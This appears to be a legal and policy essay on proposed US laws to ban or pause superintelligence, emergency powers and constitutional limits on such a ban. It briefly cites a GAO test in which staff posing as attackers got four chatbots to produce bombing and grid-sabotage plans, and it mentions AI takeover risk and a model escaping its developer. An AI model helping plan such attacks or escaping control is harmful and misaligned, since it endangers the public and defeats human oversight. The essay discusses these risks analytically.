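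The administration has moved faster than either bill could. Its Super Intelligence Task Force has given developers of frontier models until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Outside audits are a sensible and fairly mild demand, but a company that thought the deadline unreasonable would want to know which law authorized it.

### The case for acting quickly

Supporters of fast action rely heavily on AI companies' own statements. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes past pledges by Meta to "stop development", and by OpenAI to "halt further development", if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. Sanders argues that the companies have taken no meaningful steps to keep these promises and that the law should hold them to it. Competition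 strengthens his argument, because a company that paused alone would lose ground to its rivals, while a law would stop them all.

In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Karen Kornbluh (2026), a former American ambassador who writes about technology policy, lists more recent warnings. She quotes Anthropic's statement to prospective shareholders that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". She also cites Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, who warned of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months.

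These warnings vary in value. Companies going public list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits, so Anthropic's sentence shows that the problem exists but not how likely it is to cause harm. Some critics think talk of doom is advertising because it makes the products sound powerful. That is less plausible for Christiano's warning, which would be unlikely to attract customers, but it is one researcher's estimate. Kornbluh's best-documented example is a test by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. Its staff posed as attackers and asked four leading chatbots for help with bombing a target and sabotaging the electricity grid. In less than half a day each, they had plans that could work. The test shows a present danger from people misusing chatbots, which a ban on superintelligence would do little to reduce.

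Kornbluh wants the government to act quickly without using emergency powers. She proposes that Congress write companies' duties into law, set firm deadlines for an expert agency, and specify default rules that take effect automatically if the agency misses a deadline. Her model is a 1984 hazardous waste law, in which Congress phased in a ban on burying untreated waste. Each stage took effect on a fixed date unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards by then. This gave companies that had gained from delay a reason to want the standards finished.

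Sanders's pause would work similarly, since development would stay frozen until the new agency had rules, but it has no end date. If a president refused to nominate anyone to run the agency, or the Senate refused to confirm a nominee, the freeze could last for years without anybody deciding that it should. Kornbluh's version is safer because Congress would choose the default rule in advance, and that rule would not have to stop development entirely.

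She also explains that creating an expert agency is no longer enough, because the Supreme Court has let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies, so the regulator may do what the president wants. She would let citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce the law. The same concern applies to Sanders's bill, because the president can fire a cabinet secretary at will. A president who opposed the ban could have the agency ignore violations, and one who wanted to punish a critic could have it label the critic's model superintelligent.

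### The case against emergency powers for AI

The history of IEEPA supports Frazier's warning that alarm about AI could make emergency powers routine for both state and federal officials. Presidents turned a law meant for unusual threats into the ordinary basis for sanctions, and after emergency declarations became routine, one president used them to impose tariffs.

Sanders's speech is a mild example, since he invoked no power and asked for a vote. But a later president who wanted to declare an AI emergency for another purpose, such as controlling which companies may release models, could quote a leading opponent in support. Calling AI an emergency does little for a senator who wants a law except attract attention.

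But Frazier's warning does not show that officials must wait for a disaster. If a system could escape control for good, a law that took effect only afterward would be useless. Bruce Ackerman's plan for terrorist attacks had the same weakness. Congress can act on a forecast through ordinary legislation, as it does with drugs and nuclear reactors. Frazier's warning applies most strongly to laws that let one official act alone on a forecast, and the FRONTIER Act's "imminent catastrophic risk" provision comes closest to that.

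Rozenshtein is more worried about what a president would do in a real AI crisis. In a lecture published as *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), he argues that emergency powers were limited in the past mainly because emergencies were rare and temporary. AI could remove that limit by letting foreign attackers constantly find and exploit weaknesses, so that the threat never recedes.

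Rozenshtein imagines an adversary using AI to attack the power grid, banks or water systems. Within hours the president invokes IEEPA, the Defense Production Act and his inherent authority, and AI systems monitor all network traffic and screen financial transactions. The attack might be over in 48 hours, but the monitoring stays and becomes the starting point for the next emergency. Rozenshtein gives three reasons why nobody would stop it: the president acts before Congress can, secrecy hides the details, and courts defer. He adds that the president's own AI systems might soon determine what counts as a threat. A judge cannot cross-examine such a system, and officials might be unable to explain its conclusion even if they wanted to.

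The pattern has precedents, including the phone records program that ran for 14 years after September 11. But Rozenshtein overstates how automatically courts defer. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's tariffs, which he gave as an example of emergency power, four months after the lecture. In his scenario, IEEPA could support screening foreign payments, but it does not authorize reading Americans' messages. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act restricts that, so the president would have to rely on inherent authority, as George W. Bush did in 2001. Monitoring therefore has the weakest legal basis of the measures, and its secrecy would also make it the hardest for courts and voters to end.

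### Could an ordinary ban still violate a right?

Supporters of the ban can reply to civil libertarians that a law passed by Congress and open to challenge in court suspends no right. They are mostly correct. Congress may ban dangerous products under its power over interstate commerce, and in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court interpreted that power broadly enough to cover marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use. Due process also does not entitle each company to a hearing before Congress passes a general law. But a law can violate rights even if Congress passed it, as it did the 1942 law used to prosecute Fred Korematsu. Several parts of Sanders's bill could violate a right, depending on how Congress writes the details.

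The ban's definition of superintelligence is the part most likely to fail in court. A criminal law must make clear what it forbids, and in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because judges had to guess which crimes were risky enough to count. A developer often cannot know what a model will be able to do until after training it, and whether someone could "easily" modify it depends on what other people invent later. A developer who guesses wrong could face twenty years in prison. Congress could fix this by punishing only people who knew that their system crossed a measurable line, or by letting developers ask the agency for a ruling in advance. The Constitution also forbids retroactive punishment, so prosecutors could not charge anyone for developing a model before the ban took effect, though they could charge people who kept it afterward.

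Destroying a model would raise questions about property rights, though owners usually get no compensation when the government destroys something dangerous. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down a landowner's cedar trees, without paying for their value, to protect nearby apple orchards from a fungus. The more serious risk is that officials could wrongly label a model superintelligent and permanently destroy it. The AI Kill Switch Act would preserve the weights of a model that the government shut down. Sanders's bill could require the same until a judge had ruled, though if the officials were right, somebody could steal the weights of a superintelligent model in the meantime.

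The pause would probably not require compensation at first. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners near Lake Tahoe could not build for 32 months while planners wrote rules. The Supreme Court held that a temporary ban is not automatically a taking, but suggested that judges should be especially skeptical of one lasting more than a year. If the pause dragged on because nobody had set up the agency, companies would have a much better claim to compensation.

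Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms they propose to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act restricts both building such weapons and sharing information about them. Nobody seriously claims a right to build a hydrogen bomb, but the restriction on information led to the injunction against *The Progressive*. If officials treated publishing a new training method as an attempt to get around the superintelligence ban, they would revive that dispute, and researchers would have a strong First Amendment defense. A clause expressly protecting publication would avoid most of the problem, but it would leave the methods available to anyone who wanted to break the law.

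### Keeping state governments working

States may have to respond to an AI disaster before Congress agrees on a response, and some are considering powers of their own. Kornbluh reports that proposals in an expert report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, would let the state order a dangerous model shut down. But an attack on electricity or communications could leave a state unable to assemble its legislature or replace officials it had lost.

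Legal scholars have written a good deal about governors' emergency powers but much less about legislatures'. That neglect is harder to justify now that many legislatures have taken power back from governors after COVID-19. Thirty-five state constitutions contain versions of a "continuity of government" provision that the federal government drafted during the Cold War, mainly with nuclear war in mind. The provisions typically let a legislature arrange quick temporary replacements for dead or missing officials and take other steps to keep the government running. Legislatures have rarely used them, so courts have had little chance to interpret them.

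Many of these provisions fit AI badly because they apply only to disasters caused by "enemy attack". A foreign government's AI-assisted attack on the power grid might qualify, but a model that escaped from an American company would probably not, because there would be no enemy. Washington State's voters widened their provision in 2019 to include catastrophic incidents, and other states could do the same before an emergency.

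States that widen the conditions for using emergency powers should also review the powers themselves. Some of these provisions let legislators depart from the state constitution whenever they judge that following it would be impracticable or cause undue delay. Read broadly, this is a general emergency clause, which the US Constitution lacks, and the legislators who would use it also decide when it applies. The federal Bill of Rights would still bind the state, but protections found only in the state constitution, such as explicit privacy rights or limits on how long an emergency may last, could be set aside.
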